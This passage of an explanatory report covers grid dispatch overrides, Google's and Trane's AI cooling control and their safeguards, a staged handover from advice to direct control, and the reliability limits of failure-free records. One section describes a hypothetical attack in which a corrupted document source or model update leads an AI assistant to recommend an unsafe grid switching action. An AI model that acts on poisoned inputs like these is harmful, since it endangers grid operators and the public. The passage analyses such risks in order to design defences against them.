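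NESO publishes figures with and without this exclusion, and uses the figure without it as its headline rate. Both figures leave out energy that engineers could not have used in time, such as energy from power stations that need long notice. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026) puts the lowest achievable headline rate at about 21%, based on current understanding.

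Engineers can cause a skip by accepting poor advice or prevent one by overriding it, so the number of skips does not measure how many recommendations they rejected.

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends the cheapest available unit | No skip | Skip, if the engineer uses a dearer unit |
| Software recommends a dearer unit | Skip | No skip, if the engineer uses the cheapest |

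Another problem is that the method assesses each five-minute period separately, while engineers try to keep costs down over the whole day. A battery that discharges at four in the afternoon may be empty at the evening peak, when its energy would replace far more expensive electricity. Saving the battery for the peak may therefore count as a skip at four and still save money.

Engineers also refuse some batteries deliberately. Suppose a full battery sits behind an overloaded line and plans to export power. NESO pays it to stop, but the battery is still full, so its owner plans to export again in the next half-hour and NESO must pay again. Engineers may decline the battery's price, even when it is the cheapest at that moment, because repeated payments would cost more than using another option over the whole period of congestion. NESO records these refusals as skips, though many are probably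 justified.

In October 2026 NESO opened a consultation on how to treat such batteries. Its shortlisted options include using generators before batteries, or limiting how many times a battery may charge and discharge while the line is congested. Under either option, a fixed rule would replace a judgement that engineers now make case by case.

### Skip rates in 2025 and 2026

Dyke reports that the headline rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December. It averaged 39% over the year, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026). NESO first proposed a target of 30% for June 2026. After people at its January forum asked whether that was ambitious enough, it changed the target to an average of 30% from January to June.

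NESO narrowly missed the target. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) gives an average rate of 31% for the six months, against 41% in the same months of 2025. The result would have looked worse against the original target, because the rate for June alone was 35%. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) shows a rate of 39% for July, only 2.4 percentage points better than a year earlier.

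The main complaints have been about batteries. Leading developers claimed in a 2024 open letter that the control room ignored large batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that the battery skip rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, however, it was about 44%, the same as in July 2025. Because batteries were supplying far more of the cheapest energy by then, the amount skipped rose from 61 to 166 gigawatt-hours.

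Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) is more critical. Batteries offered more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO took almost the same amount as before. This supports the owners' complaint that extra capacity brought them little extra business. It is weaker evidence that skipping increased, because some of the additional offers may have been too expensive to be needed.

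NESO suggests that in June and July engineers sometimes committed slower power stations early and kept batteries back for flexibility. When conditions changed, the batteries counted as skipped. If that explanation is right, some of the increase came from decisions that were reasonable when the engineers made them. NESO has also estimated the cost of skips, but thinks its figure is probably too high because the calculation leaves out factors such as how one period affects the next.

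### NESO's search for the causes

NESO studied the causes of skips and finished the main phase of the work in April 2026. It held workshops to collect possible causes and brought in a consultancy, Baringa Partners, for machine learning. NESO's root-cause analysis report, *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, covers 25 hypotheses, tested with more than 25 datasets and 70 variables.

The analysts first measured how each suspected cause correlated with the skip rate, both in the same period and after a delay. They then ran Granger tests, which check whether a factor's past values improve a forecast of the skip rate based on the rate's own past. To examine several causes together, they used methods such as double machine learning, which predicts both the suspected cause and the skip rate from other variables, subtracts those predictions, and looks for a relationship in what remains. In all, they compared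 more than 8,000 combinations of causal models.

They rated each cause as weak, moderate or strong, mainly by these thresholds.

| Rating | Effect on the skip rate | Share of skipped or out-of-order energy affected | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Below 0.5% | Below 1% | Below 0.3 |
| Moderate | 0.5% to 2% | 1% to 5% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Strong | Above 2% | Above 5% | Above 0.7 |

"Out-of-order energy" here means energy that engineers accepted although cheaper energy was available. The analysts used judgement when more than one measure applied. A factor can be rated strong without being the dominant cause. For example, a factor that affects 6% of the skipped energy qualifies.

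Frequency response had a strong effect, as the worked example would suggest, and so did reserve services, under which NESO pays units to stay ready to change their output at short notice. A unit providing either service can appear to have been skipped while it is doing what NESO pays it to do. NESO concluded that such limitations in the measurement method had the largest impact.

Zonal allocation was also a strong factor. In these cases, a cheaper unit is left unused in one zone while a more expensive one runs in another. NESO plans to monitor whether upgrades to its systems reduce the problem.

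Individual operators' decisions received a weak rating, while SORT's dispatch advice and the Open Balancing Platform each received a moderate one. This counts against the idea that skips mostly come from particular engineers ignoring good software, and supports the point that software can cause skips when people follow it.

The weak rating, however, covers only differences between individual engineers. If every engineer on every shift overrides the same advice for the same reason, a comparison of individuals will not detect it. Engineers' choice to keep spare capacity, or headroom, before the daily peak is probably an example. NESO rated this separately as having a moderate effect, with a clear relationship for some units.

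Experience made little difference overall. The analysts found a moderate relationship for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, which might mean that newer engineers dispatch differently. It might also be chance, because weather and faults can make an average over a few shifts unusually high or low. NESO says the finding has "clear limitations".

In January, NESO rated the actions taken to create spare upward capacity as a moderate cause of skips. By April it had lowered the rating to weak, because detailed modelling suggested that the original correlation was spurious. NESO had also paid some wind farms to reduce production, and it raised its rating for the energy bought to replace their output from weak to moderate. The attempt to explain skips by the combined effect of many variables was inconclusive.

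These are reasons to treat the ranking as provisional, and so is NESO's role in investigating its own performance. The study also doesn't establish the acceptance rate. Its purpose was to explain skips, and a high or low skip rate is compatible with almost any number of overrides.

### Watching grid operators at work

Operating data cannot show what people do between seeing a recommendation and acting. For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, and spoke with four of them. One of their decision-support tools was GridOptions, which was still in early development.

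The operators compared GridOptions' strategies with their own judgement. They used other software in much the same way, moving between forecasts, live measurements, electricity prices and weather reports to test an idea about what was happening. According to Koster, they wanted to verify both the system's output and their own choice because they would have to answer for the decision.

One incident shows how much work an operator may have to do when conditions on the grid differ from a software forecast. An operator saw the load on part of the network reach 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no overload there. He prepared a backup plan and kept watching. When the load reached 120%, he devised two ways of rerouting the power, but neither solved the problem in simulation. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that area without its usual protection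 against a further failure.

Once the immediate danger had passed, the engineer arranged for two producers to cut their output enough to remove a 50-megawatt surplus. He looked for the cause only afterwards, and found that a plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 megawatts. He had been right to trust the live readings over the forecast, but when he decided to do so, he could have explained only that the two disagreed.

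Operators need time to check a recommendation. During an emergency, they sometimes watched only the bars showing line loads, and strategic information distracted them. The same person might study a recommendation closely on a quiet night and barely read it in a crisis, so an average acceptance rate for the year would combine careful reviews with cursory ones.

Koster observed the operators for a single working day and could not film or photograph the room. He did not count how often they followed GridOptions. TenneT's operators were dealing with a few overloads, while NESO's have to issue balancing instructions every few seconds, so the Dutch habit of checking each problem across several screens may not carry over to NESO.

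### What to record about an override

Regulators may also want to know why an engineer acted. After a heatwave strained the British grid in June 2026, whistleblowers alleged that NESO had encouraged control room staff to conceal or alter records. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses and found no evidence for the allegations (LBC, *Staff at Britain's grid operator did not cover up blackout risks*).

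Records can be incomplete without anyone hiding them. In a critical blog post, *NESO is Playing With Fire*, Turver writes that the investigators found no voltage or stability logs for the week in question and could not establish why. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, asks in its *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*, among other questions, what the control room decided, why, and whether its records are sufficient to tell.

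To learn from overrides, an operator would need to keep at least the following:

- The recommendation as the engineer saw it, with the time, the software version and the data behind it.
- What the engineer did and when, including any partial or delayed acceptance.
- The engineer's reason at the time, chosen from a short list, with room for a note.
- Anything discovered later, such as a faulty sensor or a plant producing more than it had declared.
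- A colleague's later judgement of whether the decision was reasonable.

Software can log the recommendation and the response automatically, but engineers have to take time to give their reasons. If NESO's engineers overrode 5% of 200,000 actions in a month and took 20 seconds to explain each override, the explanations would take about 56 hours, much of it when the engineers were busiest. Requiring reasons only for large or unusual overrides and a random sample of the rest would be more practical. Software could then help to sort the notes. NESO reports that an independent review of its control room in 2025 recommended a tool for processing free text.

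Reviewers should look at a sample of acceptances as well, because bad advice that everyone follows leaves no overrides to investigate. They should judge each decision using only what the engineer could have known, and learn the outcome afterwards. Otherwise they will tend to approve of lucky decisions and criticise unlucky ones. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened under a rejected recommendation. A simulation can estimate fairly well what running a different generator would have cost, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a bridge that stayed open and did not fall should have been closed.

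In some cases, engineers could also write down their own choice before the software shows its recommendation. If they would have made the same choice anyway, their acceptance is little evidence of the software's influence. If they often change their minds after seeing the advice, reviewers can check whether the changes were improvements. This is feasible in training or on a quiet shift, but not when instructions go out every 13 seconds.

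The right fix depends on why engineers override a recommendation. Repeated notes that a battery failed to respond suggest that the software has poor data about it. If engineers keep saving batteries for the evening peak, the software's objective may cover too short a period, and its developers could extend it. Developers should be wary of using the raw log to retrain a model. If they treat every decision in it as correct, the model will learn from the engineers' mistaken overrides and from approvals they gave without reading the recommendation.

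The form engineers use to log their decisions can distort the record. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a written explanation, a tired engineer has a reason to accept, especially if managers use the explanations to assign blame. An operator could reduce this pressure by also asking for a reason after some acceptances, and by keeping reviews of the records separate from decisions about pay and discipline.

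## Moving from recommendations to direct control

Carrying out a recommendation takes work even when the engineer agrees with it. Staff at Google's data centres found this work burdensome enough that they asked whether the software could act by itself. Google's account of the resulting change is probably the clearest published record of an operator moving a machine-learning system from advice to direct control, in which nobody has to approve each action.

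### How Google's cooling system began to act

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to carry away. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Staff vetted and applied the settings. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned good practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But the operators also found that applying its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar energy savings without the manual step. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres.

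The 2018 system repeated this cycle every five minutes:

1. Thousands of sensors gave a snapshot of the cooling plant, which went to Google's cloud computers.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded combinations that broke its safety constraints and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
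4. The cloud computers sent the chosen settings back to the data centre.
5. The control system on site checked them against its own constraints and then applied them.

A five-minute cycle produces 288 sets of settings a day. Someone who spent two minutes vetting each set would need more than nine hours, which is longer than a full shift. The 2016 version may have issued advice less often, but it is easy to see why operators complained about the work. Their complaint is little evidence of whether their checks were useful, though. Gamble and Gao don't report how often staff had rejected a recommendation, or how many of those rejections were right. Those figures would have been the best evidence for or against removing the check.

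### Eight safeguards

Google listed eight mechanisms to keep the system within bounds. Gamble and Gao explain only some of them in detail, so several of the failures in the right-hand column are inferences from how the mechanisms work.

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the software drops actions in which it has low confidence | A guess about conditions unlike the training data |
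| Two-layer verification: the cloud system and the site each check the settings | A bad choice by the model, or an instruction that breaks a local limit |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | Settings that looked safe in advance but push the plant past a limit |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation | Harm that grows while the plant waits for a person |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | A sudden change of settings that itself disturbs the plant |
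| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A lost connection that leaves the plant following old instructions |
| Conventional rules as a backup | A plant with no controller once the AI is off |
| Human override, which takes precedence over any AI action | A problem that no automatic check covers |

Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

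Eight safeguards that depend on the same data give less protection than eight independent ones. If a temperature sensor reads two degrees too low, the neural networks, both layers of verification and the monitoring may all underestimate the plant's temperature, and human override helps only if somebody notices the error.

The failover depends on the data centre being able to return to the conventional rules that ran its cooling before the AI arrived, with results the operators can roughly predict. Other infrastructure may lack such a fallback. The hypothetical bridge, for example, has no neutral state, because either leaving it open or closing it can do harm.

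Gamble and Gao put the energy savings at 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. They compared the electricity used per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal) with the historical baseline before AI control. These are the company's own figures, and they cover cooling only. Changes in equipment or server load since the baseline period could explain part of the difference. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement over time to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They give no comparable figure for the 2016 advisory system, so their results don't show how much direct control added to the savings already achieved through its advice.

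### The trials with Trane

Google and DeepMind later ran a better-controlled test with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions.

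The learned system, BCOOLER, ran the cooling plant on alternate days, and Trane's rule-based controller ran it on the others. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Each trial took three months. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The rule-based controller had been tuned beforehand, so savings at a typical building might be larger. The gap between these results and Google's 30% may be due as much to differences in the baselines as to the software.

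BCOOLER had direct control by the definitions used here, although Luo and colleagues call its outputs "recommendations". Once an operator had switched on AI control, the building's management system accepted those outputs without further human approval, provided they passed its own safety checks.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's effect on energy use and on 24 readings that had to stay within limits. For a reading with an upper limit *u*, BCOOLER kept a combination only if *μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*, where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions for that reading and *σ* is their standard deviation. The more the predictions differed, the further below the limit their average had to be.

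From the combinations that remained, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times on each day it was in charge, it experimented by favouring promising actions on which the networks disagreed, to learn from the result. Every experiment had to pass the same limits, and a slightly inefficient quarter of an hour does little harm in a shopping centre. The owner of a power grid would need a much stronger reason to allow such experiments.

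The team gave the learned model only some of the decisions. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, but the model's horizon was only 15 minutes, so a hand-written rule set how many chillers to run. BCOOLER had no control over the order in which the chillers ran, which involved planning over weeks.

#### Writing down the limits

The facility managers helped set BCOOLER's operating limits, 59 on the settings and 24 on the readings. BCOOLER chose the settings, so it could guarantee that they stayed within their limits. It could only predict the readings, which stayed within their limits about as often as they did under the rule-based controller.

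The managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to express every limit as an inequality. Some of the limits conflicted, and on several occasions no possible action satisfied all of them, so BCOOLER produced none and the plant went back to the ordinary rules. The team also found that the old controller did sensible things the new one was not allowed to do, and worked with Trane to relax the limits that prevented them.

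These mistakes were fairly easy to find because a limit that is too tight stops the machine from doing something. But the machine's owner may not learn that a limit is missing until the machine does harm. One way to look for missing limits before then is to compare the machine's choices with an experienced person's, as the team regularly compared them with the old controller's.

#### Data that hid a fault

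BCOOLER's early models had a serious defect that ordinary accuracy tests missed. The historical data came from the rule-based controller, which repeatedly chose many of the same settings. A model could therefore predict the plant's behaviour well from the weather and the load alone, but it would be useless for choosing settings because it ignored their effects.

The engineers found the defect by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected, such as that running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. They built up a list of a few dozen such relationships, and a model's score on them became the main test of whether to deploy it. They also chose which inputs each part of the model received, and trained it only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten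 times as much data.

Sensors also caused trouble because some were stuck, some drifted, and some used different units from the limits. In one example, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, whose upper limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is one only if the main sensor is correct. Otherwise, the water is warmer than the managers wanted, even though every check shows it within the limit.

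Control reverted automatically to the fallback system if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Staff at either company could also switch the AI off if they were uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Because the AI and the fallback ran the building on alternating days, everyone also knew that the fallback worked, though the researchers don't mention this benefit.

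### Direct control in 2025 and 2026

Both cooling examples are old. Google's account is from 2018, and one of the Trane trials ended in November 2021. Relays and train protection still act directly on fixed rules, but there are few recent public examples of learned systems that act directly, and the best documented is a short trial.

National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026) describes software that adjusts a data centre's power use in real time. The British network company and its partners report that the software cut the demand of a cluster of 96 Nvidia processors by more than a third in under a minute without disrupting critical computing. The trial lasted several days and included more than 200 simulated grid events, according to T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026). In one event, the software reduced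 the load by about 30% within 30 seconds, too fast for a person to approve each step. The software controlled a customer's computers, not the grid itself.

Operators of industrial data networks, which connect machines in factories and plants, are also cautious. Timo Lindfors heads the networks business at Advania, an IT company that recently surveyed this market. He told the Finnish technology publication ETN that industry rarely lets AI make decisions on its own. He said customers want the AI to explain what it proposes, why, and with what risks, and staff then make the change themselves or let the AI carry it out. Lindfors knew of no industrial network in Finland where AI made changes without human approval. He is well placed to judge, but this is his impression. ETN gives no percentages, and Advania sells services in this market.

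Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Support for operators can stop well short of direct control, as it does in the British grid's main AI programme.

### NESO's Volta programme

NESO is developing machine learning for forecasting and dispatch under a programme called Volta. Its planned tools include a real-time demand predictor, an Advanced Scheduling Adviser and a "Grand Optimiser".

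The scheduling adviser would help engineers choose which generators to have ready between four hours and a day ahead, which is now a largely manual process of 47 steps. *Volta* (2025), NESO's registration document for the project, describes the goal as a proof of concept that makes recommendations from static historical data and explains them. Engineers could change its parameters and ask for new recommendations. NESO expected the £1 million project to reach the stage of "bench scale research", which is far from operational use.

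Shadow running means giving a system live data and comparing its choices with people's, without letting it act. *Volta programme*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, includes a roadmap from the third quarter of 2025. The roadmap appears to schedule shadow running of the predictor and the scheduling adviser in the Ahmadi control room for around the third quarter of 2026, and of the complete system for 2027.

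Work on the predictor has progressed most visibly. NESO (2025) planned to offer Volta's version to the control room as a proof of concept for experts to assess. It had already given the control room a first real-time prediction tool, separate from Volta's, which engineers were to test until its full launch, expected by March 2026. NESO intends to improve that tool with Volta's results in the first quarter of 2027. None of this is direct control, because a prediction has no effect until someone acts on it.

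Progress on the rest of Volta is harder to track. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026), published in June, lists the scheduling adviser and the Grand Optimiser among its work for the two financial years to March 2028. It does not confirm that shadow running had begun, and NESO scheduled its next progress report for December 2026. A study comparing Volta with dispatch systems in other countries is complete, and NESO says the study produced 20 recommendations for the next phases.

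NESO says Volta is meant to "aid real-time decision-making", and Woodhouse (2026) also presents it as decision support. But Ahmadi's slides refer to "enhanced or automated operator decision support", and NESO's goals for 2031 include a "safe path to automation". Engineers already send instructions in bulk through the Open Balancing Platform. If a future optimiser fills in those instructions and an engineer presses the button to send them every few minutes, the control room could come close to direct control without anyone having decided to adopt it.

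### A staged handover

These organisations' practices suggest a handover in four stages, although none has published an account of completing all four with one system. Google went from recommendations to direct control within narrow limits, and NESO plans to begin with shadow running. Lindfors would start AI on tasks where people can contain any harm, then relax the limits as it proves reliable. The tests in the table are proposals based on the problems these projects had.

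| Stage | What the machine may do | Evidence that would justify the next stage | What should trigger a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Choose, with no effect | Its choices stay within the limits in every season, and reviewers who don't know their origin rate them at least as good as people's | Missing data, or choices that nobody can explain, should send it back to the developers |
| Approval | Act after a person says yes | Its actions have the effects it predicted, and reviewers find that most rejections were unnecessary | A harmful action that a person approved, or effects well outside the predictions |
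| Direct control within narrow limits | Act alone where people can quickly reverse the result | It breaks no limit over an agreed period, and the fallback works in every drill | A broken limit, a lost connection, no permissible action, or an operator's unease |
| Direct control within wider limits | Act alone on more, one limit at a time | The same evidence, gathered afresh for each new limit | The same events, and any change of sensors, equipment or model until someone has tested it |

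Shadow running is cheap and safe, but BCOOLER's early models show how it can mislead engineers. During shadow running, all of the system's data come from operation by the existing controller or staff, and a model can make accurate predictions without having learned what its own actions do. Engineers therefore need to test how the model responds to changes in the settings, as Luo and colleagues did, before giving it any control.

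The owner of the invented bridge could have the software record each time it would have closed the road, and ask an engineer to judge each case from the raw readings. A year of this would give a good estimate of the rate of false alarms. It would probably give no information about missed failures, because the deck is unlikely to fail that year.

At the approval stage, the machine's choices begin to have real effects. A high acceptance rate is poor evidence for moving to direct control, for the reasons that applied to the three engineers and their 100 recommendations. A later section looks at whether people who must approve choices catch errors. The owner also learns at this stage how much work approval takes. If staff spend two minutes a week on it, direct control would save them almost no time.

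The first actions to hand over should be those that people can undo. Lindfors wants an AI to present a plan for reversing a change before making it. For the bridge, the first action could be the ten-minute red light suggested earlier, which would turn green unless a person extended the closure. The owner could later raise the limit to thirty minutes, but would then have to collect evidence on closures of that length, which cause longer queues and may tempt drivers to ignore the light.

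Owners should write down these tests before each stage begins and before anyone announces a launch date. NESO recently showed how this can work in a project that involves no AI. NESO is moving the links that carry market data and dispatch instructions to a new platform, in batches over more than six weeks, and can roll back and retry. NESO's *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) reports that the move, planned for April to June 2026, would be delayed until later in the year. Only one of the nine software suppliers for the dispatch link had completed the first round of compatibility tests.

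Returning to an earlier stage should be quicker than advancing. Control could be taken from BCOOLER automatically within one cycle, and its operators could switch it off without proving that anything was wrong. If the duty officer on the bridge needs a manager's permission to make the software's actions subject to approval again, they will wait for stronger evidence of a fault, perhaps for too long.

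The fallback also needs regular use. BCOOLER's fallback took over every other day, but after years of continuous direct control, the old rules may no longer suit the equipment and staff may have lost the skill to run it by hand. NESO will not be able to return to its older balancing systems once the Open Balancing Platform has replaced them. If an AI optimiser later ran on that platform, NESO would have to decide what takes over when the optimiser fails, and practise the switch.

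### How much a failure-free record proves

Suppose a system has made *n* decisions without a failure. If each decision fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*. The same rule applies to the sample of 300 unflagged items in the discussion of maintenance.

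| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 105,000 | 0.003% |

A system that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so one failure-free year puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 35,000 decisions, or three failures a year. After *T* failure-free years, the bound is 3/*T* failures a year, however often the system acts. To show that failures occur less than once a decade, an owner would need 30 failure-free years at one site, or one such year at 30 similar sites.

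Even this is too generous, because the decisions are not independent. Two cycles five minutes apart have almost the same weather and load, so the second adds little evidence. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, but BCOOLER's engineers retrained its model every day, so the record of earlier versions may not apply to the current one.

The greatest difficulty is that nearly all the decisions come from ordinary conditions. Suppose the year included three emergencies, such as a chiller breaking down in a heatwave, and the system handled all of them. For emergencies, *n* is 3 rather than 105,000, and the bound is 63%. A system that fails in half of all emergencies would still handle three in a row one time in eight.

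Success in ordinary operation may also come from easier conditions. BCOOLER saved the most energy when the weather was cool and the load was low. In hot weather with a heavy load, the equipment ran near its maximum, so there was less to optimise. This finding is about savings, not safety, but mistakes are hardest to recover from under heavy load. Heavy loads may also make it harder to satisfy all the operating limits at once. If no action satisfies them all, BCOOLER hands the plant back to the ordinary rules, which might then have to take over in the middle of an emergency.

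Engineers can increase *n* by simulating emergencies or staging them in controlled trials. If the data-centre software handled 200 simulated grid events without a failure, the bound would be 1.5% for events like those in the simulation, but it would not cover any event that the designers had left out.

The invented bridge has no real failures on record, so the formula gives no useful bound on how often the software would miss one. The owner could replay recordings from other bridges that deteriorated, or have engineers cut wires one by one in a similar deck awaiting demolition. Ten such tests without a miss would put the miss rate below 26% with 95% confidence, provided wires in service break in much the same way as wires that engineers cut.

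## When a machine should decide: the arguments and a worked case

A staged handover lets an owner transfer a decision carefully, but the owner first has to choose which decisions to transfer. The usual case for delegation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some operational decisions come too fast or too often for people to make them well.
2. A machine makes these decisions at least as well as the people who would otherwise make them.
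3. People can contain the harm when the machine is wrong.
4. The machine should therefore make these decisions.

The argument applies to one decision at a time, and a relay that trips a faulty power line easily satisfies all three premises. Even when the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the owner may have another option. A weight limit on a weak bridge reduces the danger and gives people longer to decide. A second officer on the night shift would answer alarms sooner. Delegation has to be better than these alternatives as well as the present arrangement. Some people also think a person should make certain decisions whatever the results, because the public should be able to hold somebody to account.

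### Decisions that come too fast or too often

Decisions that come too fast for people are a different problem from decisions that come too often. No number of people could open a circuit breaker within a tenth of a second of a fault, but an owner can hire more staff to handle frequent decisions. For example, two people could have shared the work of vetting Google's cooling settings. Google still had good reasons to automate it, since the work was tedious and mistakes did fairly little harm. Saving two salaries is a weaker reason to automate when mistakes can kill people.

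The time available for a decision also depends on when people learn of the problem. An officer may have only thirty seconds because a sensor reported late or because nobody acted on an earlier warning. An owner should find out what an earlier warning would cost before accepting that only a machine can decide in time.

### Whether the machine decides as well

The main objection to the second premise is that machines are least reliable in rare conditions, which are often the ones that matter. Bridge monitoring is an example. *Roadmap* (Laflamme, Blasch and Ubertini, 2026), a survey of AI in structural monitoring by several dozen specialists, reports that very few AI methods have reached working use. Developers lack labelled examples of damage, and most structures differ too much for a model trained on one to transfer easily to another.

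Defenders of delegation reply that people have little experience of rare conditions either. The duty officer and the on-call engineer at the invented bridge have probably never seen a bridge fail, and both may be tired at ten to three in the morning. The machine's mistakes should be compared with the ones these people would actually make, not with those of an ideal engineer with unlimited time.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because people can use information that the machine doesn't have. The officer can phone a contractor and learn that somebody is drilling next to the sensors. A person can also decide with the machine's advice rather than unaided. The careful engineer in the earlier example stopped eight of ten bad actions and wrongly rejected two of 90 good ones. If real reviewers did as well, requiring human approval would be better than giving the machine direct control, unless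 the delay did more harm than the eight bad actions would have. Many reviewers probably do worse, partly because of automation bias.

A machine may also pursue its goal well even though the goal leaves out something important. Smith (2023) describes a NASA simulator study of a newer system that tells helicopter pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Pilots responded within the expected five seconds. When they departed from the system's orders, it was mostly because they judged themselves too close to the ground to keep descending. That risk was not part of the system's goal, which was to keep two aircraft apart.

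Engineers can add a missing goal once they know about it. Older collision-avoidance equipment already gives priority to ground-proximity warnings and stops ordering descents near the ground. But software may still lack goals that nobody has thought to add. Suppose a flood makes the invented bridge the only way out of a village. Software that weighs the risk of collapse against the usual cost of a detour would close it, even though the villagers no longer have a detour. An officer would probably notice this. An owner who delegates the closure should therefore limit when the software has that power, such as by withdrawing it whenever the river authority issues a flood warning.

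### One fault in many places

The third premise, that people can contain the machine's errors, is hardest to defend when many sites use the same software. Suppose a road authority has 50 monitored bridges, with a different officer responsible for each. On a stormy night, each officer has a 2% chance of closing a sound bridge by mistake. On average one bridge closes unnecessarily, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more close is below one in a million.

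Now suppose one program controls all 50 bridges, and on 1% of stormy nights a fault makes it close every one. It wrongly closes an average of half a bridge per stormy night, half as many as the officers do. But the average doesn't show that these errors happen together. When the fault occurs, the whole region loses its river crossings at once, including those that the detours use.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, calls this common-mode risk. It traces the risk to things that otherwise separate organisations may share, such as training data, model weights, cloud services and update channels. Two bridge owners could therefore suffer the same failure at the same time because they use the same supplier.

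An owner can reduce the risk by updating a few sites at a time and by using a different kind of model at some of them. A fixed rule could also cap the number of bridges that the software may close in one night without a person's approval. But an earthquake could damage 20 bridges at once, and the software would then have to wait for approval when closures were most urgent. Owners could set the cap high enough for a bad storm and make sure somebody responds quickly when the software reaches the limit.

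### Attackers

An attacker who takes over software with direct control can use whatever powers the owner gave it. If the software only advises, the attacker still has to get a person to act, which may not be difficult. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose staff use an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document source or model update that the assistant depends on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. An operator with little time and too many alarms accepts it. Even as a hypothetical, the example counts against the idea that human approval makes a system secure.

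People can be deceived without any AI. A convincing phone call might persuade an officer to reopen a bridge. But when machines make the decisions, one successful attack can work in many places, and faster than staff can respond.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which restricts a system's authority, its connections and the amount of harm it can cause. On the invented bridge, the owner could give the software the power to close the road but not to reopen it. An attacker could then use the software to cause traffic jams, but not to send cars back onto a failing deck. The separate switch that turns the signals red when the deck sags too far should have its own sensor and no connection to the software, because otherwise the attacker could disable both.

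An attacker may be able to defeat this protection just by closing the bridge every night for a week, because somebody will switch the software off.

### Collision avoidance and the conflict at Überlingen

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of the claim that some decisions come too fast for people. Large airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) called TCAS II, which exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic controllers. If it predicts that another aircraft will come too close, it first gives a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. It may then give a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

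A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to training material in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, to its member states. In that time a controller would have to notice the conflict, choose a solution and radio it to a crew, who would have to carry it out.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

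| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, as the Tupolev's crew begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller is dealing with another aircraft and misses it |
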